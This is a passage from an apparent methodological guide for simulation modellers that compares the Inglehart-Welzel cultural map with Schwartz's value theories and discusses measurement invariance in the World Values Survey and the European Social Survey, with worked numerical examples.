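| Traditional | I am very proud of my nationality | .81 | .60 |
| Traditional | More respect for authority would be good | .73 | .51 |
| Survival | Order and prices matter more than free speech and a say in decisions | .87 | .59 |
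| Survival | I am not very happy | .81 | .59 |
| Survival | Homosexuality is never justifiable | .77 | .58 |
| Survival | I have not signed a petition and would not | .74 | .54 |
| Survival | You have to be very careful about trusting people | .46 | .44 |

Inglehart had earlier used 22 questions, but this excluded any country that had not asked all of them. The remaining ten were asked in the same form in all of the first four waves. Inglehart and Welzel admit that these are not necessarily the most sensitive indicators, but the axes built from them correlate at .95 and .96 with the 22-question axes.

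Inglehart and Welzel found the axes by averaging each country's answers to each question and running a factor analysis on the averages from about 200 national surveys. They then applied a varimax rotation, which turns the two axes, keeping them at right angles, until each question is associated as clearly as possible with one of them. The traditional/secular-rational axis accounted for 46 per cent of the variation between countries and the survival/self-expression axis for 25 per cent, a total of 71 per cent.

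Inglehart and Welzel repeated the analysis with the answers of 165,594 individuals from 65 societies. The questions formed the same two groups, but the axes now accounted for only 26 and 13 per cent of the variation, so the map leaves out 61 per cent of the variation in individuals' answers. They expected lower figures, because averaging removes much of the random error in individual answers.

Pooling people from 65 societies also means that some of the correlations between the questions will come from differences between countries. For example, religion and opposition to abortion might go together partly because Pakistanis differ from Swedes on both. An analysis of the pooled data can't show whether the same two axes would appear among the residents of one city. A modeller who wants to use the axes for a single city should first run the factor analysis on respondents from that city's country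 alone.

### From answers to coordinates

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, rebuilt the map in order to place language models on it, following the WVS Association's current instructions. These start from individuals. Tao and colleagues expressed each answer as a number of standard deviations from the average of all respondents, extracted two components from the ten standardised answers, and gave each respondent a score on both. They then rescaled the scores:

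horizontal position = 1.81 × self-expression score + 0.38

vertical position = 1.61 × secular-rational score − 0.01

Every respondent who answers all ten questions gets a position on the map, even though Inglehart and Welzel originally derived the axes from country-level data. A survey's position is the average of its respondents' positions, and a country's position is the average of its surveys' positions.

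This example shows how one respondent would get her position on the map. The loadings are Inglehart and Welzel's for individuals, but the answers and their distances from the average are invented. A plus sign means an answer is more secular-rational or more self-expressive than average.

| Her answer | Distance from average | Loading | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of God: 4 out of 10 | +1.0 | .70 | +0.70 |
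| Children should learn independence | +0.6 | .61 | +0.37 |
| Abortion justifiable: 6 out of 10 | +0.8 | .61 | +0.49 |
| Very proud of her nationality | −0.8 | .60 | −0.48 |
| More respect for authority: a good thing | −0.7 | .51 | −0.36 |
| Chooses order and free speech (mixed) | +0.3 | .59 | +0.18 |
| Very happy | +1.2 | .59 | +0.71 |
| Homosexuality justifiable: 7 out of 10 | +0.9 | .58 | +0.52 |
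| Has signed a petition | +1.2 | .54 | +0.65 |
| Careful about trusting people | −0.6 | .44 | −0.26 |

Her score on an axis is roughly the sum of its five products divided by the sum of its five squared loadings. (This ignores the weaker link between each question and the other axis, which the full calculation includes.)

secular-rational score = 0.72 ÷ 1.85 ≈ 0.39, so vertical position = 1.61 × 0.39 − 0.01 ≈ 0.6

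self-expression score = 1.80 ÷ 1.52 ≈ 1.18, so horizontal position = 1.81 × 1.18 + 0.38 ≈ 2.5

Suppose she has a bad year and now calls herself "quite happy" instead of "very happy". If that answer is 1.4 standard deviations lower, her horizontal position falls by about 1.0, to 1.5. The distances that Tao and colleagues report imply that Finland and Jordan are about four units apart. One step down on a four-point happiness question would then move her about a quarter of the distance between the two countries, even though her goals haven't changed.

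Three of the five items on the self-expression axis cover happiness, trust and signing a petition, none of which is a value in Schwartz's sense. Trust is a belief about other people, and signing a petition is an action. Together, these three items make up 55 per cent of the summed squared loadings on the axis for individuals. The other two are the four-goal index and the question on homosexuality, which measures an attitude.

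This mixture is defensible for describing countries, because Inglehart and Welzel want to capture a broad outlook that emerges when people feel secure, and national levels of happiness, tolerance and political activity do tend to rise together. It causes problems when used to give agents values. If a simulated recession made agents unhappier, they would move towards survival values by definition, so the modeller could not use the result as evidence that hard times change people's goals. It is similarly circular to set an agent's values from petition-signing and then use those values to predict whether it protests. It is better to store the ten answers separately and use only the relevant ones in each rule.

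### The latest map and the eighth wave

The World Values Survey (WVS) released the latest published map in February 2023, before the data from its seventh wave were final. According to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*, the WVS closed that wave in April 2024 with an update that included data for India and Uzbekistan. The European Values Study, a sister programme, shares a core of questions with the WVS. Their joint file for 2017–2022 now covers more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries and regions, and is the best current source for a modeller who wants individual answers.

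Fieldwork for the World Values Survey's eighth wave is complete in at least one country, South Africa, according to Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Tracking the Pulse of the People*. In spring 2026, the survey's website still listed no data from that wave and no newer map. The European Values Study started its new round in a first country in December 2025, with the others to follow during 2026, according to its *Survey 2026* page. When the new data appear, modellers should check inflation in each country before interpreting a shift along the horizontal axis, because one of the axis's five questions still offers rising prices as the only economic worry.

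*Exploring the Unknown* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2005) offers a way to estimate the position of a country that neither programme has surveyed. Its model uses income per head, the share of workers in industry or services, the number of years under communist rule, and a constant for the country's cultural zone, such as Protestant Europe or the Islamic countries. The model explained 82 per cent of the variation in countries' positions in the first three waves. Economic factors alone explained 76 per cent of the variation on the self-expression axis but only 33 per cent on the traditional axis, where a society's religious and political history matters more. The estimate is a national average, so a modeller cannot use it to determine how widely residents differ or which residents hold which views.

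## Do the Schwartz and Inglehart-Welzel dimensions measure the same thing?

The two theories' dimensions only partly measure the same thing. One of Schwartz's two axes closely matches one of Inglehart and Welzel's when countries are compared, but the overlap is small between individuals, and Schwartz's axis from self-transcendence to self-enhancement has almost no counterpart in Inglehart and Welzel's work. A modeller who has PVQ-21 scores for one city and Inglehart-Welzel positions for another therefore can't treat them as interchangeable.

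### What the questions lead one to expect

Schwartz's conservation values, which are tradition, conformity and security, should have the most in common with the Inglehart-Welzel map. Tradition and conformity seem similar to the faith, obedience and respect for authority at the traditional end of the map's vertical axis. Security seems similar to putting order first, which counts towards survival values. People who score high on conservation should therefore lean towards both traditional and survival values, so the axis from conservation to openness should run diagonally across the map.

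Self-transcendence is harder to match to the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. The map questions about trusting people and accepting homosexuality are related to universalism, but none of the ten is about wealth, success, status or helping anyone. The map questions also cover happiness, national pride and trust, which the PVQ-21 doesn't.

### Schwartz's separate theory for countries

The Inglehart-Welzel map describes countries, so its proper counterpart is Schwartz's theory of countries' values, not his circle of personal values. Schwartz (2006) tested this second theory with data from 73 countries in *A Theory of Cultural Value Orientations*. *Testing Schwartz's Model of Cultural Value Orientations in Europe* (Dülmer, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) explains that the theory starts from three problems that every society has to solve. Each solution is a goal that the society encourages its members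 to pursue.

| Problem | One solution | Its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| How individuals relate to the group | Autonomy: people develop their own ideas and pursue their own pleasures | Embeddedness: people find meaning in the group's shared way of life |
| How to get people to work together | Egalitarianism: people see one another as equals and cooperate voluntarily | Hierarchy: people accept unequal roles and the duties attached to them |
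| How to use human and natural resources | Harmony: people fit into the world as it is | Mastery: people change the world to reach their goals |

Schwartz splits autonomy into an intellectual kind (ideas) and an affective kind (pleasure), which makes seven orientations. Researchers usually measure them by averaging the answers of a country's residents, reasoning that individual differences cancel out and the influence of the shared culture remains.

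Some values group differently among countries than among individuals. Humility, for example, belongs to tradition at the individual level, well away from power. At the country level, Schwartz groups it with power, authority and wealth under hierarchy, presumably because a society with ranks needs people who accept low ones. However, part of the difference may be statistical. *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?* (2010) attributes some of it to the small number of countries and to shifts in single items.

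The PVQ-21 measures some of the country orientations better than others. Dülmer and colleagues analysed the answers of 361,269 ESS respondents from 39 countries and regions and could separate only five of the seven orientations. They had to merge hierarchy with mastery, and the two kinds of autonomy with each other. Embeddedness correlated at −.69 with the United Nations' Human Development Index, as they expected. They also expected a clear positive correlation for autonomy but found only .16, and they doubt that the ESS items measure it adequately. A modeller who averages PVQ-21 answers by country can therefore trust the embeddedness scores somewhat, but the autonomy scores much less.

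### Between countries, one axis matches

In a 2006 comparison, Schwartz found that autonomy versus embeddedness shared 41 per cent of its variation with survival versus self-expression, a correlation of about .64. Dobewall (2013) reports in *Human values and subjective well-being* that the other correlations between Schwartz's country orientations and Inglehart's two axes ranged from −.41 to .73, with no clear pattern.

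Dobewall and Micha Strack suspected that the two theories might describe the same differences in values with axes that point in different directions. The axes of a two-dimensional map can point in any direction, because turning them doesn't change the distances between countries. They could test this directly with the fifth wave of the WVS, from 2005–08, in which the same people answered the ten map questions and responded to ten Schwartz portraits, one for each value. Using data from 46,444 respondents in 47 nations, they turned Inglehart's axes until one of them matched autonomy versus embeddedness as closely as possible.

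The best match came at 27 degrees, with a correlation of .82, or 67 per cent shared variation. The new axis is:

0.89 × self-expression score + 0.45 × secular-rational score

The weights are the cosine and sine of 27 degrees, so autonomous societies tend to be both self-expressive and secular, with self-expression counting about twice as much. Norway and Sweden are in the top right corner of the original map. After the rotation, they stay far to the right but move towards the middle of the vertical axis.

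The remaining axes, secular-rational values and Schwartz's country axis from hierarchy and mastery to egalitarianism and harmony, had a correlation close to zero both before and after the turn.

The correlation of .82 is between autonomy and a rotated axis, not the published self-expression axis. If the two map axes are uncorrelated and equally spread across these countries, the published axis would correlate with autonomy at about .82 × 0.89 = .73. Dobewall and Strack also chose the angle that best fit these 47 nations, so the correlation would probably be a little weaker in other sets of countries.

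### Between individuals, the overlap is small

Dobewall and Strack compared the two sets of dimensions in the same 46,444 people. The highest correlation they could obtain was .24, or 6 per cent shared variation, between Schwartz's openness versus conservation and a diagonal across Inglehart's axes that gives secular-rational and self-expression values equal weight. Schwartz's other dimension, self-transcendence versus self-enhancement, was only weakly related to either of Inglehart's axes.

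Poor measurement explains some of this. With one portrait per value, the higher-order values had alphas of only .38 (openness) to .51 (conservation). If half of the variation in each score were error, the correlation without error would be .24 ÷ .5 = .48, still far from a match. The WVS version may also measure self-transcendence too narrowly. Its only universalism portrait is about nature, so it leaves out equality and understanding people who are different, the parts of universalism that should be closest to self-expression.

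Beckers and colleagues avoided both problems by giving the 40-item portrait questionnaire to 762 members of a German online panel in 2010. They compared it with the long post-materialism index and with Welzel's self-expression scale, which combines attitudes to homosexuality, abortion and divorce with questions about child-rearing and gender equality. This scale differs from the map's horizontal axis because it includes abortion and child-rearing, which belong to the vertical axis.

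No correlation exceeded .4 in either direction. Both Inglehart-Welzel measures rose with universalism and self-direction. They fell with security and with tradition and conformity, two values that Beckers and colleagues had to merge. Welzel's scale also rose with stimulation and hedonism, while post-materialism fell with achievement. Benevolence was related to neither measure, so the two theories overlap on concern for humanity but not on care for the people one knows. The panel members were volunteers with an average age of 37, and over half had the highest German school qualification, so the correlations might differ somewhat in the whole population.

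Dobewall and Rudnev (2014), in *Common and Unique Features of Schwartz's and Inglehart's Value Theories*, compared the theories question by question, using multidimensional scaling to place all 20 WVS items on one chart. At the individual level, Inglehart's items formed a single line across Schwartz's circle, from between stimulation and self-direction to near security and tradition. No Inglehart item fell in the regions of self-transcendence or self-enhancement, and Schwartz's items did not cover Inglehart's survival values.

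The part of Inglehart's scheme that has no counterpart in Schwartz's therefore depends on whether one compares countries or individuals. It is mostly the secular-rational axis for countries, after rotating the axes, and survival values for individuals.

### Why do countries match better than people?

One reason is that averages have less random error. Another, which would remain even with perfect questionnaires, is probably that the Inglehart-Welzel map captures a direction in which countries differ from one another, but not the main direction in which people within many countries differ.

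Two diagonals can also summarise Schwartz's circle. One runs from protection (conservation and self-enhancement) to growth (openness and self-transcendence). The other runs from a social focus (conservation and self-transcendence) to a personal focus (openness and self-enhancement). In *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, Strack and Dobewall (2012) estimated how much of the variation in PVQ-21 answers each diagonal accounts for in 33 countries. A country's average position between protection and growth correlated at .78 with its socioeconomic development, which Inglehart and Welzel think moves countries across their map. Within countries, this diagonal accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in Austria in 2002 but only 2 per cent in Turkey in 2008. The diagonal from social to personal focus always accounted for at least 10 per cent. *Relations Among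 Higher Order Values Around the World* likewise concludes that the contrast between growth and protection is pronounced only in richer countries.

In the German panel, post-materialism correlated positively with universalism and self-direction, which are growth values, and negatively with security, tradition, conformity and achievement, which are protection values. Where residents hardly differ on this diagonal between growth and protection, an Inglehart measure has little variation to correlate with. This fits Welzel's 2010 finding, which Beckers and colleagues summarise, that people with stronger self-expression values also cared more about independence and other people's welfare, but only in countries where self-expression was high on average. A link estimated in Germany may therefore be absent in Turkey.

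The Turkish figure calls for some caution because, in 2008, a general tendency to rate all the portraits alike accounted for 32 per cent of the variation in Turkish answers, more than in any other sample. This tendency may have hidden some real differences between growth and protection.

### Which theory better predicts attitudes?

Beckers and colleagues first predicted attitudes from background characteristics such as age, gender, education, religiosity and political orientation. They then added each set of values in turn. The table shows the percentage of variation in each attitude that the predictors explained.

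| Attitude | Background only | With post-materialism | With Welzel's scale | With Schwartz's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility to foreigners | 31 | 35 | 35 | 58 |
| Assisted dying and related choices | 22 | 22 | 29 | 25 |
| Casual sex and prostitution | 20 | 20 | 35 | 35 |
| Unfaithfulness | 8 | 9 | 10 | 16 |

Post-materialism added very little. Schwartz's values did much better on hostility to foreigners, while Welzel's scale did better on assisted dying. Welzel's scale includes a question about abortion, but its advantage on assisted dying was almost the same without that question.

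The comparison somewhat favoured Schwartz's theory. Beckers and colleagues used three scores for it (they had to leave out self-enhancement because it overlapped too much with the others) but only one for each of the other two measures. They also corrected Schwartz's values for measurement error but used plain sums for the other two. Modellers usually give simulated agents plain scores, which include measurement error, so they shouldn't expect Schwartz's values to explain as much as they did here.

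Copying the coefficients into a decision formula would also be risky. Once conservation was in the model, openness to change was associated with more hostility to foreigners, contrary to what Beckers and colleagues had predicted, probably because the predictors overlap strongly. In a simulation, the formula would make agents who are more open to change more xenophobic than less open agents with the same conservation score.

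Datler, Jagodzinski and Schmidt (2013), in *Two theories on the test bench*, reached a different conclusion using representative survey data from West Germany. According to Dobewall, both theories predicted attitudes and behaviour well, but Inglehart's dimensions had more explanatory power, while Schwartz's model was more internally consistent. The two studies used different samples and different Inglehart measures, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Inglehart's dimensions also have an advantage in this comparison because they already include attitudes and an action. For example, someone's view of abortion will help to predict their view of related moral questions.

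Rudnev (2011) proposed a fairer comparison, in which researchers would take a leading paper from each side and run all its analyses on both sets of dimensions. On present evidence, neither theory is better for every topic. If a simulation is about abortion law or gay rights, answers to the relevant questions on the Inglehart-Welzel map are probably the best predictors available. For immigration, or for a policy that resembles none of the map's ten questions, Schwartz's values look like the better choice.

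### A volunteer and a careerist

Suppose a simulated city contains a devout woman who spends her evenings helping refugees and a secular man who cares most about his career. The table shows their average PVQ-21 answers, where 6 means "very much like me", and their positions on the Inglehart-Welzel map. Each person's answers average 4.0 over all 21 items.

| | Volunteer | Careerist |
|---|---|---|
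| Self-transcendence | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| Self-enhancement | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| Conservation | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Openness to change | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Map: traditional (−) to secular-rational (+) | −1.5 | +1.9 |
| Map: survival (−) to self-expression (+) | +2.5 | +2.5 |

On Schwartz's axes, they differ greatly in self-transcendence and self-enhancement but hardly at all in conservation and openness. Their conservation scores are similar for different reasons: hers comes mostly from tradition, his from security and conformity. On the Inglehart-Welzel map, they differ only vertically. She rates God's importance at 10 and the justifiability of abortion at 1, he rates them at 1 and 10, and they agree on the other eight questions. If a standard deviation is about three points on both scales, those two answers put them 3.4 units apart, nearly the distance between Finland and Jordan.

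Now suppose she loses her faith and comes to share the careerist's views on God and abortion, but keeps helping refugees. On the Inglehart-Welzel map, she moves to the same point as him. Her Schwartz score for conservation falls from 4.2 to about 3.5 as religious custom stops mattering to her, but she remains as far from him as before in self-transcendence and self-enhancement.

If the city then plans a refugee shelter on their street, a model that uses map positions will make the two agents react identically, all else being equal. A model that uses Schwartz's values can make her welcome the shelter while he worries about the value of his flat. If an abortion referendum had been held before she lost her faith, their map positions would have shown that they disagreed, whereas their conservation and openness scores would have suggested that they agreed.

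### Can scores from one survey stand in for the other's?

A country's position on the Inglehart-Welzel map can roughly substitute for its average score on one Schwartz dimension, autonomy. With a correlation of .82, predicting a country's autonomy from its rotated map position leaves a typical error of √(1 − .82²) ≈ 0.57 standard deviations, compared with 1 for guessing the average every time. This is accurate enough to check whether a simulated country is roughly in the right place, or to estimate autonomy for a country that only the WVS has covered. The map can't supply a country's position between hierarchy and egalitarianism or between mastery and harmony.

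People's answers to the Inglehart-Welzel map questions predict their openness too poorly to replace Schwartz's measure for individual agents. With a correlation of .24, the typical error is 0.97 standard deviations, only 3 per cent smaller than if we guessed the average for everyone. A correlation of .4, the highest that Beckers and colleagues found for any single value, would reduce the error by 8 per cent.

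The damage would also be easy to overlook. If a modeller predicted each agent's openness from its map position, the predicted scores would have only about a quarter of the real spread, so the agents would be far too alike. Adding random variation would restore the spread and make a histogram of the scores look right, but about 94 per cent of the variation between agents would be noise, and most agents would have the wrong values.

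A modeller who needs both kinds of score for the same agents should take them from people who answered both sets of questions. The fifth and sixth waves of the WVS included both sets, and copying each respondent's answers to both keeps whatever relation they have in that country. The drawback is that these waves used the ten-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, which Dülmer and colleagues rejected for their own work because it has one item per value and leaves out important concepts. *Elements of Schwartz's Model in the WVS*, a more recent attempt to fit Schwartz's, Inglehart's and Hofstede's dimensions into a single scheme, uses the same ten items, so it can't capture those concepts either.

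It is usually better to take the agents' values from only one survey. The ESS is the better choice if it covers the country and the simulation depends on how people weigh their own interests against other people's, because the Inglehart-Welzel questions contain almost no information about this trade-off.

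## Can value scores be compared between countries and groups?

Value scores are only partly comparable between countries. Within Europe, researchers can often compare how values relate to age, attitudes or voting in different countries. But when two national averages differ, researchers often can't tell whether people hold different values or only answer the questions differently. Researchers also disagree about how to test whether the Inglehart-Welzel measures are comparable.

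The property they test for is measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in different groups.

### Three levels of invariance

Item 19 of the PVQ-21 describes someone who believes that people should care for nature. It is one of the three universalism items. Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, set out the usual model of how a person's universalism leads to an answer:

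answer = intercept + loading × universalism + error

The loading here is a slope rather than a correlation. It is how much the answer rises when universalism rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer of someone whose universalism is zero on the model's scale, so it shows how readily people agree with the item whatever their values. The table lists what each level of invariance requires, with an invented example of how item 19 could fail to meet it.

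| Level | Requirement | How item 19 could fail | What researchers can compare if the level holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same items belong together in every country | In one country, caring for nature goes with following tradition, not with equality and tolerance | Only the general structure |
| Metric | The loadings are also equal | In one country, people with weak and strong universalism give nearly the same answer | How values relate to other variables |
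| Scalar | The intercepts are also equal | One translation sounds more like "keeping things tidy", which is easier to agree with | Average scores |

Suppose two countries have the same average universalism, at zero on the model's scale, and item 19 has a loading of 1 in both. Its intercept is 4.5 in the first country and 4.9 in the second. The average answers will be 4.5 and 4.9, so the second country will appear to care more about nature. If the other two universalism items work identically in both countries, the second country's universalism score will be 0.4 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.13 too high. For a value with only two items, the error would be 0.20. If universalism were 0.4 lower in the second country, the difference in intercepts would hide this, because the average answers to item 19 would be identical.

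Translation is one possible cause. Zercher and colleagues also mention a general tendency to agree and a wish to give socially desirable answers, both of which may vary between cultures. Centring the scores removes the difference if people in one country agree more readily with all 21 portraits by the same amount, but it barely helps if they agree more readily with only one.

To test for invariance, researchers fit one model to all the countries, then force the loadings to be equal across countries, and then the intercepts as well. After each step they check how much worse the model fits. A common measure is the comparative fit index, on which values above .90 count as acceptable. A drop of more than .01 after a step suggests that the parameters set equal in that step differ between countries.

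### Europe in the first ESS rounds

Davidov and colleagues ran these tests on the answers of 39,596 people in 20 countries, using the seven values they could distinguish. They first had to add five links between items and values those items were not meant to measure. The fit index was then .91, and it stayed there with equal loadings but fell to .82 with equal intercepts. A modeller could therefore compare how security relates to attitudes to immigration in Portugal and Finland, but should not rank all 20 countries by how much they value security.

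Tests on smaller groups of countries gave better results. For Denmark and Spain, Davidov and colleagues let the intercepts differ for five items, on modesty, proper behaviour, equal treatment, loyalty and success. Researchers call this partial scalar invariance, and many accept it if each value still has at least two items with equal loadings and intercepts. With this adjustment, Spaniards scored 0.91 points higher on security and 0.42 higher on power and achievement, while Danes scored 0.40 higher on hedonism. Three other differences were 0.10 to 0.12, small enough that a single item with unequal intercepts could reverse them in ordinary average scores.

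Two countries can each be comparable with a third without being fully comparable with each other. Danes were comparable with both Spaniards and Belgians on all seven values, but Belgians and Spaniards were comparable with each other on only five. A modeller who wants agents from all three countries should test comparability across all three together.

Modellers usually give agents simple scores, which are averages of the answers, and partial invariance is not enough to make those scores comparable. The differences between Denmark and Spain are between latent means, which the model estimates after allowing for measurement error and the five unusual items. Simple scores still include whatever makes those items unusual. Zercher and colleagues cite a simulation study by Holger Steinmetz in which comparisons of simple scores were safe only with full invariance.

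In the second ESS round, even configural invariance failed across the full set of countries. Comparisons over time within one country are safer. Davidov compared the first two rounds separately in each of 19 countries and found average values comparable in all of them, although the model needed changes in ten. A change in Spain's security score between 2002 and 2004 is therefore easier to interpret than a gap between Spain and Denmark.

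### Translation and the number of items

Davidov and De Beuckelaer (2010), in *How Harmful are Survey Translations?*, tested whether a shared language makes the PVQ-21 more comparable. They used the second and third ESS rounds and treated the language regions of Belgium and Switzerland as separate countries. The table shows how often values failed to reach partial scalar invariance.

| | Different languages (30 pairs) | Same language (16 pairs) |
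|---|---|---|
| At least one value failed | 73% | 50% |
| At least two values failed | 33% | 13% |
| At least three values failed | 20% | 0% |

With so few pairs, the gap between 73 and 50 per cent could be due to chance, though the difference is in the same direction in all three rows. Countries that share a language also tend to share other parts of their culture, and Davidov and De Beuckelaer could not separate the effect of language from that of culture. A shared language does not guarantee comparability either. English-speaking and Dutch-speaking pairs passed for every value in both rounds, but French-speaking and German-speaking pairs almost never did. Hedonism was the hardest value to compare between countries with different languages.

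Using more questionnaire items helps make more values comparable between countries. In *A comparison of the invariance properties of the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21* (2012), Cieciuch and Davidov gave the 40-item questionnaire to 602 students in Poland and 602 in Germany. With all 40 items, they could compare the averages of nine of the ten values, all except stimulation. When they repeated the analysis on the same answers with only the 21 items closest to those in the ESS, they could no longer compare hedonism or benevolence either, which left seven values.

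Spare items help because partial invariance requires only two items per value to work the same way in both countries. A value measured with four items can still be compared if two of them fail, but a value measured with two needs both to work. Cieciuch and Davidov were able to drop six poorly fitting items from the longer questionnaire. Their participants were students, mostly women in both countries, so the count of nine may not hold for whole populations, but spare items should still be an advantage.

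The new ESS scale measures each value with a single item, so researchers can't test it for invariance without first combining values. For the longer PVQ-RR, Schwartz and Cieciuch found metric invariance for almost all 19 values across 49 cultural groups. They did not expect scalar invariance with so many groups, and they warn that comparisons of averages may be biased. However, they consider metric invariance enough for comparing how groups rank the values. That seems too generous, because if people in one country agree unusually readily with the benevolence items, benevolence will also rank too high there.

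### Approximate invariance

Exact equality is a strict requirement because no two translations work exactly alike. A newer method lets loadings and intercepts differ slightly between groups. The researcher specifies in advance that the differences should average zero and have a small variance, such as 0.01. About 95 per cent of them should then be smaller than 0.2, and the analysis flags any that are clearly larger.

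Zercher and colleagues applied the exact and approximate tests to universalism in the 15 countries that took part in all six ESS rounds from 2002 to 2012. They treated each country in each round as a separate group, which gave them 90 groups. They could compare the averages of 37 groups under the exact test and 73 under the approximate test.

*Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2018) extended the approximate test to all four higher-order values in 15 countries over the same six rounds. (It reports 274,447 respondents, whereas Zercher and colleagues count 173,071 in their 15 countries.) Openness to change and self-enhancement passed in almost every round. Self-transcendence and conservation, which are probably the most relevant to policies such as refugee shelters and curfews, passed only in some countries.

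Small differences are still unreliable under approximate invariance. If intercepts can differ by up to 0.2, a gap of 0.91 in security is convincing, but a gap of 0.10 is not.

### The dispute over the World Values Survey

The WVS covers much more varied societies than the ESS, so invariance is harder to achieve. The formula for the Inglehart-Welzel map still applies the same weights and zero points to every respondent. Alemán and Woods (2016) tested the value scales built from WVS data and found them comparable mainly among rich democracies. Rudnev (2016) reports in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* that he and Hermann Dülmer had earlier tried a similar test, but their models never reached a solution because the questions worked so differently across countries.

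This could happen with the map's question about happiness. Leitgöb, Kley and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Comparative Research*, cite evidence that people in some cultures understand happiness as an individual achievement, while people in others understand it as connectedness with others. If so, "very happy" does not mean the same thing everywhere, yet the answer moves every respondent's score the same distance towards self-expression values.

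Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, reject the tests themselves. Their example is emancipative values, an index of support for personal freedom and equality, similar to Welzel's self-expression scale. They argue that an index's national averages may be strongly linked to other facts about countries, such as how democratic they are, even if its items don't correlate at all among individuals. In their view, these outside links are the best evidence that an index is valid. In a reply that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel complains that researchers who insist on internal coherence often discard measures that have exactly the expected outside links.

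Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Invariance?*, add that answers have little room to vary when a country's average is close to the top or bottom of the scale. Suppose half of a country's people say yes to one question and 95 per cent say yes to another. The correlation between the two answers can't exceed .23, even if everyone who says yes to the first also says yes to the second. In a country where half say yes to each question, it could be 1. The test could therefore fail even if people in both countries understand the questions the same way.

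They also treat values as a formative construct, meaning that the items together make up the thing measured, much as income, education and occupation make up social status. Such items need not correlate, but the standard tests assume a reflective construct, in which one underlying value causes all the answers.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) that Welzel and his co-authors give too little theoretical reason for treating values as formative, and ignore how hard it is to validate such measures. They also dispute the argument about correlations. Statisticians can estimate the correlation between the attitudes behind yes-or-no answers even when nearly everyone says yes, though less precisely. Their most important objection is that correlating national scores with an outside measure already assumes that the scores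 are comparable. In *Against the Mainstream* (2023), Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert maintain that a failed test is an artefact of differing averages on closed scales, and offer a mathematical proof.

Welzel and his co-authors establish that a failed invariance test doesn't prove that people understood the questions differently, but they may have. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a study in which invariance failed for a question about pride in one's country's social security system. When the researcher asked respondents what they had been thinking of, the answers differed between countries. Even when a test fails only because of the limits of the scale, if nearly everyone in a country gives the top answer, a modeller can't use the scores to tell its moderately liberal residents from its very liberal ones.

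The critics are right that correlations with outside measures are weak evidence of comparability. Suppose true national scores correlate at .80 with democracy, and differences in how people answer add an unrelated error with a standard deviation half that of the true scores. The correlation would still be .72, even though a typical country's score would be wrong by half a standard deviation. If people in democracies also agree more readily with liberal-sounding statements, the error could even strengthen the correlation. Such correlations therefore support broad claims, for example that emancipative values are stronger in more democratic countries, but they can't show that the gap between two particular countries is real.

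More recent work treats failed invariance tests as less decisive. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, uses ESS data and argues that invariance is valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison of countries' average scores. Kusano and colleagues (2025) argue that strict requirements can hide meaningful differences between countries. A reply to them, *The mismeasure of comparability*, agrees that researchers should check whether a failure makes a substantive difference, but doubts that correlations with outside indices can settle the question. However, Leitgöb and colleagues point to several simulation studies in which failed invariance biased comparisons, and they note that researchers still know little about what causes invariance to fail. For a modeller, the likely size of the error matters more than whether a questionnaire passes the tests.

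### Several countries or one city

Small errors in average scores can have large effects in a simulation. Suppose agents from two countries support a curfew if their raw security score is above 5. People in the two countries value security equally, and scores in each country are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 4.5 in the first country but 4.9 in the second, where people agree more readily with the security items. About 31 per cent of the first country's agents would support the curfew, compared with 46 per cent of the second's. This difference would come entirely from how people answer the questionnaire.

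The modeller could instead measure each agent's score relative to its own country's average. This removes the error, but also any real difference between the countries, such as the 0.91-point gap in security between Spain and Denmark. Running the simulation both ways is worthwhile because, if the result changes, it depends on a comparison between countries that the data may not support.

Where the data exist, it is better to estimate a separate decision formula for each country. Suppose a regression predicts support for a policy as a + b × security. If everyone in the country scores 0.4 too high on security, the estimated a will be lower by 0.4 × b, and the predictions will be unaffected. A formula borrowed from another country doesn't include this correction, so it requires metric invariance for b to be right and scalar invariance for a to be right as well.

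Simulating a single city therefore avoids most of these problems if its residents answer in one language and the modeller estimates the formulas from the same country's data. The remaining errors concern differences between individual residents.

Many cities are more mixed, however. In Barcelona, people would answer in Catalan or Spanish, and in Brussels, in French or Dutch. The ESS also includes immigrants, who may answer in a different style even when they use the local language. A modeller of Brussels could at least compare the two language versions across Belgium, since the second ESS round had 759 respondents in the French-speaking part and 1,019 in the Dutch-speaking part. A national sample will rarely contain enough people from a small immigrant group to run the test, so the modeller should check whether the results change when that group's scores move up or down by a few tenths of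 a point.

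## What does a value score tell us about one person?

A value score is weak evidence about any one person. A country's average poorly predicts a particular resident's values, and those values poorly predict any single thing the resident does. Both are much more useful for large groups.

### From a country to a resident

If values differed mainly between countries, a modeller could give every Spanish agent the Spanish average and lose little information. Dülmer and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in each PVQ-21 answer comes from differences between countries in a given ESS round, which the table shows as a percentage. The rest comes from differences between people in the same country and round.

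| Value | Variation between countries, by item (%) |
|---|---|
| Stimulation | Adventure 2.8, new things 4.7 |
| Self-direction | Own ideas 4.3, own decisions 4.8 |
| Universalism | Equal treatment 4.8, listening to others 5.5, nature 5.7 |
| Conformity | Proper behaviour 7.7, following rules 7.8 |
| Benevolence | Helping 7.2, loyalty 8.8 |
| Tradition | Customs 8.6, modesty 10.0 |
| Power | Respect 8.7, wealth 11.9 |
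| Security | Safe surroundings 8.7, strong state 13.0 |
| Achievement | Admiration 10.2, success 12.0 |
| Hedonism | Seeking fun 8.1, having a good time 14.4 |

The average is 8 per cent, so about 92 per cent of the variation is between people who live in the same country at the same time.

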